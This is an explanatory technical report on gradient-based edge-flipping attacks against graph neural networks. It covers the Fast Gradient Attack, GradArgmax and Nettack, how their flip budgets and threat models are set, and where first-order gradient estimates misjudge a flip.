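# Gradient-based edge-flipping attacks on graph neural networks, and how their perturbation budgets are set

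## Graph classifiers, edge flips and what the attacker knows

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them. The nodes might be people linked by friendship, or papers linked by citation. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that predicts something about a node or a whole graph from a description of each node and the pattern of links. Because the links are an input, someone who can add or remove a few of them can sometimes change the prediction without changing the model.

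The basic change is an edge flip, which adds a link between two unlinked nodes or removes an existing link. Two papers opened the study of such attacks on graph neural networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced several more attacks, one of which chose its flips using the gradient, the derivatives of the model's loss with respect to each link.

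A graph of $N$ nodes is stored as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $N \times N$, with $A_{uv}=1$ if a link joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Links such as friendships run both ways, so $A$ is symmetric and flipping one edge changes both $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$. Work on citation networks usually ignores the direction of a citation and treats the link as two-way. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers used throughout this literature, each row has 1,433 entries recording which words the paper contains. A node's degree is its number of links.

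### The graph convolutional network

The usual test subject is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their two-layer version computes

$$Z=\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\hat A\,\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\hat A X W^{(0)}\big)\,W^{(1)}\Big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2},\qquad \tilde A=A+I .$$

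Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that a node's own features count alongside those of its neighbours. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds the node degrees after that addition. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are learned weights.

For each node, a layer takes a weighted sum of the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, then multiplies the result by the learned weights. The first layer also applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer takes the first layer's output as its input. Softmax then turns the final scores into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability the model gives to node $v$ belonging to class $c$.

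Degree normalisation gives the link between $u$ and $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. Suppose a node has three links, so $\tilde d=4$. A neighbour with no other links has $\tilde d=2$ and enters the sum with weight $1/\sqrt 8\approx 0.35$. A neighbour with 99 links has $\tilde d=100$ and enters with weight $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$, about a seventh as much. If an attacker adds a fourth link to the node, its $\tilde d$ rises to 5, the weight of 0.35 falls to 0.32, and the weight on the node's own features falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A single flip can therefore bring in a new neighbour and also reduce the weight on the existing neighbours and the node's own features.

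In a two-layer graph neural network with fixed weights, a node's prediction depends only on the nodes within two links of it and on those nodes' degrees.

Kipf and Welling trained the model on 20 labelled nodes per class, which is 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, and the model had to label the rest. So few labels are enough largely because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class, so averaging over a paper's neighbours mostly combines papers on the same subject. This averaging also makes the model vulnerable. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, points out that the fixed averaging in $\hat A$ cannot give some neighbours more influence than others and mixes features across class boundaries wherever a link crosses one. An attacker can cause this mixing deliberately by adding a link between nodes of different classes.

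### Labelling nodes and labelling whole graphs

Everything so far concerns node classification, where a few nodes in one large graph are labelled and the model predicts labels for the rest. Dai and colleagues also attacked graph classification, where the data are many separate graphs, each with one label. The standard example is a collection of molecules sorted by function.

A classifier of whole graphs runs the same kind of layers, then applies a readout, which pools all the node vectors into a single vector, commonly by taking their sum, mean or maximum. A final classifier works on that pooled vector. In node classification, the attacker needs to disturb the small neighbourhood around one node in a graph that may have thousands, and the disturbance can also affect nearby nodes. In graph classification, the attacker has to change the pooled vector for the entire graph, but the graph is small,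 and flipping an edge in one molecule doesn't affect a trained model's prediction for the next.

### Who can change a link, and when

Dai and colleagues described a lender whose model scores people partly by their connections, on the reasoning that someone linked to many people with good credit is likely to have good credit too. A criminal can connect to such people on Facebook or LinkedIn at almost no cost. Zügner and colleagues described a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and edits them to change the prediction for an account he does not control. They therefore distinguished the target node from the attacker nodes, whose links and features the attacker can edit. They called an attack direct if it edits the target itself and an influencer attack if it edits only other nodes.

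Neither scenario lets the attacker edit the whole graph, though many experiments do. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) objects to edge flipping in general because changing existing links requires permission to edit them, and large edits across a network can set off alarms. This is one motive for another family of attacks, which add new nodes, such as fake accounts, and leave the existing links alone. The objection applies especially to deletions, since a fraudster can befriend a stranger who accepts but cannot end a friendship between two other people.

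Attacks are classed as evasion or poisoning, depending on when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph that a trained model makes predictions on, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the owner trains the model on it. Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is more realistic for node classification, because the nodes to be labelled are already in the graph during training and the owner would retrain on the current graph. That depends on how often the owner retrains, since a model that serves predictions for months between training runs is open to evasion in the meantime.

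Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found that Nettack did more damage to undefended models after retraining, even though the new weights could adapt to the altered links. With one flip per target, it caused the models to misclassify 27.8% of targets when the weights stayed fixed and 32.5% after retraining, averaged over three citation networks and four types of model.

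### What the attacker knows

The model under attack is called the victim. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the victim's weights, and can differentiate through the model. In the grey-box setting, as Ngo and colleagues define it, the attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the victim's weights. Without those weights, the attacker usually trains a surrogate classifier on the same data, chooses flips that fool the surrogate, and relies on the same flips to fool the victim. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither weights nor labels and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

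Dai and colleagues divided the attackers with less knowledge more finely, into three levels. The strongest of these sees the victim model's confidence in each class, the next sees only the predicted label, and the weakest can query the model on some examples but must then attack others without any queries.

A surrogate need not closely resemble the victim. Nettack's surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU, so its two weight matrices merge into one, $W$, and its scores are $\hat A^2 X W$. Zügner and colleagues chose it because they could quickly compute the effect of a flip on it. In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues gave each attack one fixed type of surrogate regardless of the victim, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture.

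Papers disagree on which attacks count as white-box, grey-box or black-box. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* classes surrogate attacks as black-box and calls them "transfer-based". *PEANUT* (2026), which proposes a black-box evasion attack, cites Nettack as an example of a white-box method, while Ngo and colleagues count Nettack as grey-box. Below, "grey-box" means any attack that takes its gradients from a surrogate trained on the victim's data.

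In an adaptive attack, the attacker has ordinary white-box access and also knows every detail of the defence. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), a paper on cleaning up attacked graphs, tests its defence against both grey-box poisoning and adaptive attacks. A defence that withstands only the grey-box attacks may do so because the attacker did not know about it.

Some attackers want to change the label of one or a few chosen nodes and leave everything else looking normal, while others want to lower the model's accuracy over the entire graph. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, call the first an integrity attack and the second an availability attack, and judge the second easier to detect when the attack is by poisoning. The more common names are targeted and global. Dai and colleagues, however, call their attack non-targeted even though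 it works on one chosen node or graph at a time, because their objective counts any wrong answer as a success. A targeted attack in the older sense pushes the model towards one particular wrong class. Here a targeted attack is one aimed at chosen nodes, whatever wrong label they end up with.

### The graphs used for testing

Most of the node-classification results come from six graphs. The counts below come from Kipf and Welling for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, from Zügner and colleagues for PolBlogs, and from Ngo and colleagues for the other two.

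| Dataset | Nodes are | Nodes | Links | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 |
| Citeseer | papers | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 |
| PubMed | papers | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 |
| PolBlogs | political blogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 |
| Squirrel | Wikipedia pages | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | papers | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 |

Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilic. Squirrel is heterophilic, meaning its links mostly join nodes of different classes. It is also far denser, with about 42 links per node compared with two in Cora. The large graph, ogbn-arxiv, is included to test scale, and only three of the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues ran finished on it within their 120-hour limit.

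Papers sometimes use different graphs under the same dataset name. Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 links in Cora and 3,668 in Citeseer. Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML, a different version of Cora with 2,810 nodes, and kept only the largest connected component of each network, which cut Citeseer to 2,110 nodes. A 5% budget on Cora allows 253 flips by Ngo and colleagues' count and 271 by another count.

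### The attacker's problem

The pieces now fit into one statement. The attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix $A'$ that solves

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(A',X)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{u<v}\,|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta ,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $A'$ must again be a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones with no links from a node to itself. The sum counts flipped pairs, and the budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of flips allowed, though researchers set and report that number in several different ways. Zügner and colleagues let the same budget pay for changes to node features as well; with the features left alone, their constraint is the one above.

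The attack loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is a differentiable quantity that the attacker wants to increase. For one target $v$ with true class $y$, it might be $-\ln Z_{vy}$, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to $y$. For an attack on overall accuracy, it is a sum of such terms over many nodes. The attacker often does not know the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, but can use the model's predictions instead.

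Sun and colleagues showed that one formula covers both evasion and poisoning, which differ only in $\theta$. For evasion, $\theta$ is a constant, obtained by training on the original $A$. For poisoning, $\theta$ depends on the candidate $A'$ because it solves a second problem, $\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta;A',X)$. This makes the attack a bi-level problem, and in principle the attacker must train a new model to evaluate each candidate.

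*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives each pair of nodes a variable $s_{uv}$, equal to 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 if not, so that $A'_{uv}=A_{uv}+(1-2A_{uv})\,s_{uv}$. The factor in brackets is $+1$ for an unlinked pair, so a flip adds the link, and $-1$ for a linked pair, so a flip removes it. The attacker has to choose the best set of at most $\Delta$ flips from the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs.

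Trying every subset of flips is infeasible for all but the smallest budgets. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so there are $2708\times 2707/2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ node pairs that could be flipped. There are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two flips, $8.2\times10^{18}$ to choose three, and $5.5\times10^{30}$ to choose five. A computer that could test a million altered graphs per second would need under four seconds to test all single flips, about 78 days for two flips and some 260,000 years for three. On ogbn-arxiv, there are 14.3 billion possible single flips.

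Even if the attacker can flip only the target's own links, exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as the budget grows. A node in Cora has 2,707 possible partners, so trying every one-flip attack is trivial for evasion, but five flips allow $1.2\times10^{15}$ combinations. For poisoning, each trial requires a full training run.

Gradient attacks avoid the enumeration by treating the entries of $A$ as continuous variables. The GCN formula is still defined for such values, including at positions where no link exists, so one backward pass through the model gives a derivative for every pair of nodes. The Fast Gradient Attack uses the largest usable derivative to choose the next flip.

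## How the Fast Gradient Attack chooses an edge

In *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) presented the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) partly as a privacy tool. A member of a social network might want to rewire a few links so that a classifier can no longer identify him. Given a graph, one target node and a number of flips $K$, FGA makes one flip at a time, each time choosing the flip with the largest estimated effect on the target's loss.

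### From the target's loss to the link gradient

The attacker begins by training a two-layer GCN on the original graph in the ordinary way. After that the weights stay fixed. The attacker then writes the cross-entropy loss for the target node $t$ alone:

$$L_t=-\sum_{k} Y_{tk}\ln Z_{tk}=-\ln Z_{ty}.$$

Here $Y_{tk}$ is 1 for the true class $y$ and 0 for every other class, so only the true class's term is nonzero. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the true class a probability of 90%, 0.7 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%.

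Training lowers a loss of this kind by changing the weights. The attack raises it by changing the adjacency matrix. One backward pass through the GCN gives the link gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of $A$:

$$g_{ij}=\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}=\sum_{c}\,(Z_{tc}-Y_{tc})\,\frac{\partial S_{tc}}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

where $S_{tc}$ is the target's score for class $c$ before the softmax. The bracket is negative for the true class and positive for all the others. An entry therefore has a positive gradient if increasing it lowers the true class's score or raises the scores of rival classes, and a rival counts for more if the model already gives it a high probability.

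The matrix $g$ is not symmetric, even though $A$ is. The entry $g_{tv}$ measures what happens when the target takes in more of node $v$'s vector. The entry $g_{vt}$ measures what happens when $v$ takes in more of the target's vector, which affects the target's score only by way of $v$. An edge flip changes both entries of $A$, so Chen and colleagues average the two derivatives and set the diagonal to zero, which rules out links from a node to itself:

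$$\hat g_{ij}=\hat g_{ji}=\frac{g_{ij}+g_{ji}}{2},\qquad \hat g_{ii}=0 .$$

### Signs, sizes and impossible flips

A flip changes $A_{ij}$ by $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying the derivatives by that change gives a first-order estimate of what the flip does to the loss:

$$\Delta L_t\approx (g_{ij}+g_{ji})(1-2A_{ij})=2\,\hat g_{ij}\,(1-2A_{ij}).$$

As in Xu and colleagues' formula, the factor $1-2A_{ij}$ gives the direction of the flip. Adding a link with a positive gradient should raise the loss, as should deleting one with a negative gradient. The absolute value of $\hat g_{ij}$ estimates the size of the effect.

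Many large gradients are of no use to the attacker because an entry of $A$ can only be 0 or 1. Raising the loss would require a weight above 1 for a linked pair with a positive gradient, or below 0 for an unlinked pair with a negative gradient. Chen and colleagues discard these pairs and flip the pair with the largest $|\hat g_{ij}|$ among the rest. The attacker then recomputes every link gradient on the altered graph, using the same model weights, and repeats until it has made $K$ flips. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the target's label has already changed, so it always makes all $K$ flips.

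Implementations differ in how they check whether a flip is possible. Chen and colleagues check the *original* graph. Read literally, this would let the attack add the same link twice, because the pair remains unlinked in the original graph after the first addition. *AGSOA* (Chen and Zhou, 2024), a later gradient attack, checks the current graph instead. It adds a link only where the gradient is positive and the current entry is 0, and deletes one only where the gradient is negative and the current entry is 1.

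GreatX, a software library of graph attacks, multiplies the gradient by $1-2A$ for the current graph and takes the largest value. This gives the same flip as Chen and Zhou's rule, as long as some flip has a positive estimated effect. If none does, the library still flips the pair expected to harm the attack least, because its loop runs for the whole budget. The library also leaves out the averaging step. When the attacker may change only the target's own links, the library ranks them by the target's row of $g$ and ignores the matching column, so it can choose a different edge than the 2018 formula would.

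Chen and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graph before testing it. They called this a white-box attack, but in this report's terms it is poisoning with a surrogate, because the gradients came from a GCN trained on the clean graph, while the GCN under attack learned different weights from the altered one. The link gradient holds the weights constant, so it omits the effect a flip has on the victim through retraining. They also tested the same altered graphs against five other node embedding methods, including DeepWalk and node2vec, which learn from random walks along the links.

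### Three flips worked by hand

We can illustrate the arithmetic with a classifier much simpler than a GCN, with one layer and no learned weights. A node's score is the mean of its own feature and its neighbours' features, and the classifier assigns class A if the score is positive. The target's own feature is $+1$ and its three neighbours have $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, so its score is $2/4=0.5$ and the classifier puts it in class A.

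The attacker wants to lower the score $s$, so the attack loss is $-s$. (Cross-entropy would rank the flips identically here, since with a single score it multiplies every gradient by the same positive number.) Treating the target's links as continuous variables gives

$$s=\frac{x_t+\sum_u A_{tu}x_u}{1+\sum_u A_{tu}},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{tu}}=\frac{x_u-s}{n},$$

where $x_u$ is node $u$'s feature and $n$ is the number of values in the mean, at first 4. For a node with feature $-1$ the derivative is $(-1-0.5)/4=-0.375$. For a node with feature $+1$ it is $(1-0.5)/4=0.125$.

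Linking the target to a new $-1$ node should lower the score by 0.375, and removing one of its $+1$ neighbours should lower it by 0.125. The existing $-1$ neighbour also has a derivative of $-0.375$, but the attacker discards that pair because the link already exists. Linking the target to a new $+1$ node would raise the score. The attack therefore adds a link to a new $-1$ node.

The true score after that flip is $1/5=0.2$, a fall of 0.3, somewhat less than the estimate. The attacker recomputes the gradient and goes on:

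| Flip | Score before | Values in the mean | Estimated change from adding a −1 node | Estimated change from removing a +1 neighbour | True score after adding a −1 node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.240 | −0.160 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −1/7 ≈ −0.143 |

After two additions the score is exactly 0, on the boundary between the classes. The third addition takes it clearly below zero.

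Each addition makes the next one weaker, because the next neighbour's feature is averaged with more values. Recomputing the gradient after each addition accounts for this. An attacker who reused the first gradient would expect three additions to lower the score to $0.5-3\times0.375=-0.625$, which is more than four times as far below zero as the actual score.

On the third flip the two estimates are equal, so they do not favour either choice. Removing a $+1$ neighbour at that point would have lowered the score to $-1/5$, further than the addition does.

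### Direct, indirect and unlimited attacks

Chen and colleagues ran FGA in three forms, which differ only in the node pairs the attacker may flip. In a direct attack, every flip must involve the target. They reasoned that this form is realistic because people can easily manage their own contacts but know little about ties beyond their friends. In an indirect attack, no flip may involve the target. They suggested that a network's manager might prefer this form because it is better concealed. In an unlimited attack, the attacker can flip any pair. On Cora, a direct attack has 2,707 candidate pairs, and each of the other two forms has more than 3.6 million.

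The indirect form resembles the influencer attack of Zügner and colleagues, but gives the attacker far more access. In their experiments, Zügner and colleagues used five randomly chosen neighbours of the target as influencers, and every flip had to involve one of them. Chen and colleagues let the indirect attacker rewire links between any nodes other than the target.

An indirect flip can change the features that reach the target or the weights on them. If the attacker links one of the target's neighbours to a node of another class, that node's features reach the target through the GCN's two layers. The new link also raises the neighbour's degree, which reduces its influence on the target. If the target has three links and the neighbour was linked only to the target, the new link cuts the neighbour's weight from 0.35 to $1/\sqrt{4\times3}\approx0.29$.

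Most indirect candidates have no effect on the target's prediction. Only nodes within two links of the target affect a two-layer GCN's prediction for it, so a pair with both ends farther away has a gradient of exactly zero. If 40 nodes, counting the target, lie within two links, then 107,500 of Cora's pairs, about 3%, have at least one end among those 40. Even an unlimited attack therefore chooses, in practice, among the pairs near the target.

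### The memory cost of a dense matrix

Graph software normally stores only the links that exist. Choosing a link to delete requires gradients only for those, but choosing one to add requires a gradient for every unlinked pair. The attacker therefore stores $A$ as a full $N \times N$ matrix and computes a gradient of the same size. GreatX does this even for a direct attack, where it then uses only one row.

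At four bytes per entry, one such table takes 29 megabytes for Cora, 1.6 gigabytes for PubMed and 115 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv. The backward pass needs several tables at once, to keep intermediate results as well. According to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), an attack through PubMed's dense adjacency matrix needs around 20 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues worked on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and their largest graph had 3,312 nodes.

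Time is less of an obstacle, because each flip takes one forward and one backward pass and the running time grows in proportion to $K$. When Chen and colleagues timed direct FGA and Nettack on Cora, both running times grew linearly with the number of flips, and Nettack was much slower.

An attacker can skip most of the table because only the target's surroundings matter. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) extracted the part of the graph within two links of the target, added a limited set of possible new links, and computed gradients only there. They used the GCN without its ReLU as the surrogate, which takes less computation. They still flipped one pair at a time, choosing the pair with the largest usable gradient. On PubMed, their attack ran up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack when it edited the target directly, and up to 5,753 times faster when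 it edited only the target's neighbours.

### GradArgmax and the attack called FGSM

Dai and colleagues had published almost the same rule earlier in 2018 under the name GradArgmax. They attach a coefficient $\alpha_{uv}$ to the message between each pair of nodes in every layer. Setting the coefficient to 1 for linked pairs and 0 for unlinked ones reproduces the original model, so the coefficients act as the entries of the adjacency matrix. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha_{uv}$ sums the pair's effect over all layers. The attacker greedily picks $m$ pairs to maximize the total of their absolute derivatives, adding a link where the derivative is positive and deleting one where it is negative.

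GradArgmax uses a similar rule to FGA and differs mainly in its attack setting and in which edges it can flip. Dai and colleagues take the gradient from the victim model itself and don't retrain it, so theirs is a white-box evasion attack. They also restrict flips to pairs of nodes within a set number of links of each other, because in a social network, befriending someone with no friend in common would look suspicious. FGA has no such restriction.

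Chen and colleagues state that they recompute the gradient after every flip. Li and colleagues, however, describe GradArgmax as modifying the $\Delta$ edges with the largest gradients, which suggests that the attacker ranks the edges once and takes the top $\Delta$.

The GradArgmax formula covers adding links as well as deleting them, although some later papers treat it as a deletion-only attack. The deletion-only limit comes from storage because, as Li and colleagues explain, a sparse matrix has no entries for missing links and so gives no gradients for them. In their node classification tests, Dai and colleagues allowed the attack to delete only one link, within two hops of the target, and add none. This let them run GradArgmax on a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, for which a single dense matrix would take about 23 terabytes.

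Because only one deletion was allowed, an exhaustive search could test every permitted choice for comparison with GradArgmax. On Cora, GradArgmax cut the GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3%, the exhaustive search cut it to 70.7%, and a randomly chosen deletion cut it to 78.5%. GradArgmax therefore came close to the best single deletion, but the test did not cover additions, which make up nearly all of an unrestricted attacker's options.

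Other papers call the greedy gradient attack FGSM, after the fast gradient sign method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for images. The name is misleading because the image attack changes every pixel at once by the same small amount, using only the sign of each gradient. Links in a graph can't be changed by a small amount, so the graph attack fully changes a few entries of the adjacency matrix, chosen by the size of their gradients. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a baseline they called FGSM, which is a direct attack adjusted so that the altered matrix still contains only zeros and ones. GreatX's documentation lists FGSM, GradArgmax and FGA as sharing one heuristic. In a table of graph attacks, "FGSM" usually means a direct attack much like FGA, but readers should check whether the attacker recomputes the gradient after each flip.

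### Nettack scores the flip itself

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to avoid relying on the gradient for links, because the gradient can misjudge a flip and sometimes has the wrong sign. Like FGA, Nettack makes one flip at a time and always takes the one that looks best. The difference is that it makes each candidate flip on paper and computes the resulting loss on its surrogate exactly. For target $t$ with original class $y$, the score of a candidate flip is

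$$\max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat A'^{\,2}XW]_{tc}-[\hat A'^{\,2}XW]_{ty},$$

where $\hat A'$ is the normalised adjacency matrix after the flip. This is the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the original class, and a positive value means that the surrogate misclassifies the target. FGA's cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities of all the classes, whereas Nettack's score depends only on the original class and its nearest rival.

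Doing this for thousands of candidates is practical because the surrogate has no ReLU. The product $XW$ doesn't depend on the links, so the attacker computes it once. What remains is the target's row of $\hat A^2$, whose entries are

$$[\hat A^2]_{tv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_v}}\sum_{k}\frac{\tilde A_{tk}\tilde A_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}.$$

Each term of the sum stands for a two-step path from the target to $v$ through some node $k$. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only the degrees of those two nodes and the terms for paths through them. The attacker can therefore update each entry in a fixed number of operations, whatever the size of the graph.

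That row has non-zero entries only for nodes within two hops of the target, so Nettack does little work per candidate and needs no dense table of all pairs. Before scoring, it removes candidates that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution. Chen and colleagues attributed Nettack's slower running time in their comparison to this check.

Nettack uses gradients when it changes node features. With the links and the rival class fixed, the surrogate's loss is a linear function of the feature matrix, so the derivative with respect to a feature equals the true effect of changing it from 0 to 1. This isn't true of links, because adding or removing one also changes the node degrees that the GCN divides by.

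In the worked example, exact scoring of this kind gives the same first flip as the gradient, because adding a $-1$ node lowers the score to 0.2, while removing a $+1$ neighbour lowers it only to 0.33. After two additions, exact scoring picks a deletion for the third flip, because that brings the score to $-1/5$, while another addition brings it only to $-1/7$. FGA scores these two flips equally.

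Nettack has a different weakness. Its scores are exact for the linear surrogate, but the victim is usually another model with its own weights, so the ranking can be wrong for the victim. Zügner and colleagues found their greedy gradient baseline weaker than Nettack, while Chen and colleagues found direct FGA stronger than Nettack in most cases. The two groups used different budgets and ways of choosing targets, so it is unclear from these results which way of ranking flips is better.

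### Variations on the same rule

Since FGA never looks beyond the next flip, it can commit itself early to edges that turn out to be poor choices. One response is to let earlier gradients influence later flips. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MGA*, a paper from the same laboratory as FGA, replaced the current gradient $g^k$ at step $k$ with a running total, or momentum:

$$\hat g^{\,k}=\mu\,\hat g^{\,k-1}+\frac{g^k}{\lVert g^k\rVert_1},\qquad \mu=0.5 .$$

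Dividing by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient matrix keeps a step with large gradients from dominating. With $\mu=0.5$, the influence of a past gradient halves at each further step. The attacker then flips the pair with the largest momentum, using the sign in the same way as before. In an unlimited attack on Cora, the momentum version needed 1.74 flips on average to fool the GCN, and FGA needed 2.54. But the FGA figures in that comparison match those in the 2018 paper, so the two attacks probably did not face the same trained models and targets.

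Chen and Zhou average the gradients of all steps so far, weighting them equally. They argue that this steadies the direction of the attack and keeps it out of poor local optima. The worked example shows that averaging can also hurt. On the third flip, the current gradient is tied between adding a $-1$ node and removing a $+1$ neighbour, but the average over the three steps is 0.26 for the addition and 0.15 for the removal. The attack therefore chooses the addition, although the removal would lower the score further. The early gradients came from a graph in which additions were more effective, which was no longer true by the third flip.

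The first-order rule can also be used for goals other than a wrong label. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Their attacker tries to make the victim much less or much more confident without changing the predicted class, so that accuracy stays high and the owner notices nothing. They began with FGA and changed the loss, for example to the gap between the two highest class probabilities. This often failed to lower confidence without changing the label, because a single flip could push the second class past the first.

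A variant of FGA also estimates each flip's benefit by multiplying the derivative by the change, but it uses a loss that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal across all classes. It then multiplies each flip's estimated benefit by a first-order estimate of the gap between the top two classes after the flip, which lowers the ranking of flips likely to change the label. At each step, the variant keeps and extends several partly altered graphs, while FGA keeps only one.

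Dang and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower confidence on 100 targets. Plain FGA succeeded on 76 and reduced confidence by 0.285. Their version succeeded on all 100 and reduced it by 0.364, but took 9.5 seconds compared with 4.9 for FGA. Randomly flipping the target's links also succeeded on all 100 and reduced confidence by 0.237, so on this task FGA's gradient ranking improved fairly little on random flipping.

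## Where the gradient misjudges a flip

FGA's first-order estimate is right only if the slope of the loss stays constant as a link's value moves from 0 to 1 or back. In a GCN the slope changes, because a new link also raises the node degrees the model divides by.

### The error when a node averages its neighbours

The one-layer classifier from the worked example is simple enough to give the error exactly. Suppose the target's score is the mean $m$ of $d$ values, which are its own feature and its neighbours' features. The attacker links the target to a node with feature $x$ and gives the new link a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The score and its slope are

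$$s(w)=\frac{dm+wx}{d+w},\qquad s'(w)=\frac{d\,(x-m)}{(d+w)^2}.$$

At $w=0$ the slope is $(x-m)/d$, the same estimate as in the worked example. The flip itself takes $w$ to 1 and changes the score by

$$s(1)-s(0)=\frac{x-m}{d+1}.$$

For a deletion, $x$ is already among the $d$ values and the link starts at weight 1. The slope there is again $(x-m)/d$, so the estimated effect of removing the link is $(m-x)/d$. The true effect is

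$$\frac{dm-x}{d-1}-m=\frac{m-x}{d-1}.$$

The estimate has size $|x-m|/d$ for both additions and deletions, which is too large for an addition and too small for a deletion. This happens because the slope falls as the link's weight grows, so an addition starts at the steep end of the curve and a deletion at the shallow end.

| Neighbours | $d$ | Estimate ÷ true effect, addition | Estimate ÷ true effect, deletion | Advantage to additions, $(d+1)/(d-1)$ |
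|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 49 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

In the Cora citation graph, a paper has about four neighbours on average. At a node with four neighbours, the gradient ranks the best addition above a deletion that would do 40% more damage. At a node with 49 neighbours, this error hardly matters.

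With a plain mean, the estimate always has the right sign, because the estimate and the true effect both contain $x-m$. With a GCN, even the sign can be wrong, because the gradient exaggerates two effects of a new link by different amounts, and those effects can oppose each other. Suppose the target has three links and the new neighbour has one. The gradient uses the weight the link would have at current degrees, $1/\sqrt{4\times2}\approx0.35$, but adding the link raises both degrees, so the actual weight is $1/\sqrt{5\times3}\approx0.26$. The gradient therefore overestimates the new neighbour's contribution by 37%. The new link also shrinks the contribution of the existing neighbours, and the gradient overestimates that shrinkage by only 18%.

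The two exaggerations don't cancel. For example, in a single GCN layer, a target whose own feature is 0 might get a score of 1 from its existing neighbours. If the flip adds a neighbour whose feature is 0.38, the gradient predicts that the score will rise by 0.009, but it actually falls by 0.007.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, identify the ReLU as another source of error. Its output rises by 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, but the computed derivative at 0 is 0. A hidden unit that a new link would activate can therefore contribute nothing to that link's gradient.

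### Why gradient attackers mostly add links between classes

In *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that gradient-based attacks use almost their whole budget to add links between nodes of different classes and rarely delete any. Throughout an attack, the share of links that join nodes of the same class stayed close to the lowest value possible for the number of flips.

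They explain the preference with a simplified classifier. A target has $n_1$ neighbours of its own class and $n_2$ of another class, with $n_1>n_2$, and the model's confidence in the right class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. The attacker can lower the confidence by adding a link of weight $\delta$ to the other class, or by taking $\delta$ off an existing link to the target's own class. The difference between the two resulting confidences is

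$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta}-\frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}=\frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2}.$$

For a very small $\delta$ this is negative, so adding an edge does more damage than removing one. If every neighbour shares the target's class, for example, removing one leaves the confidence at 100%, while adding one from another class lowers it.

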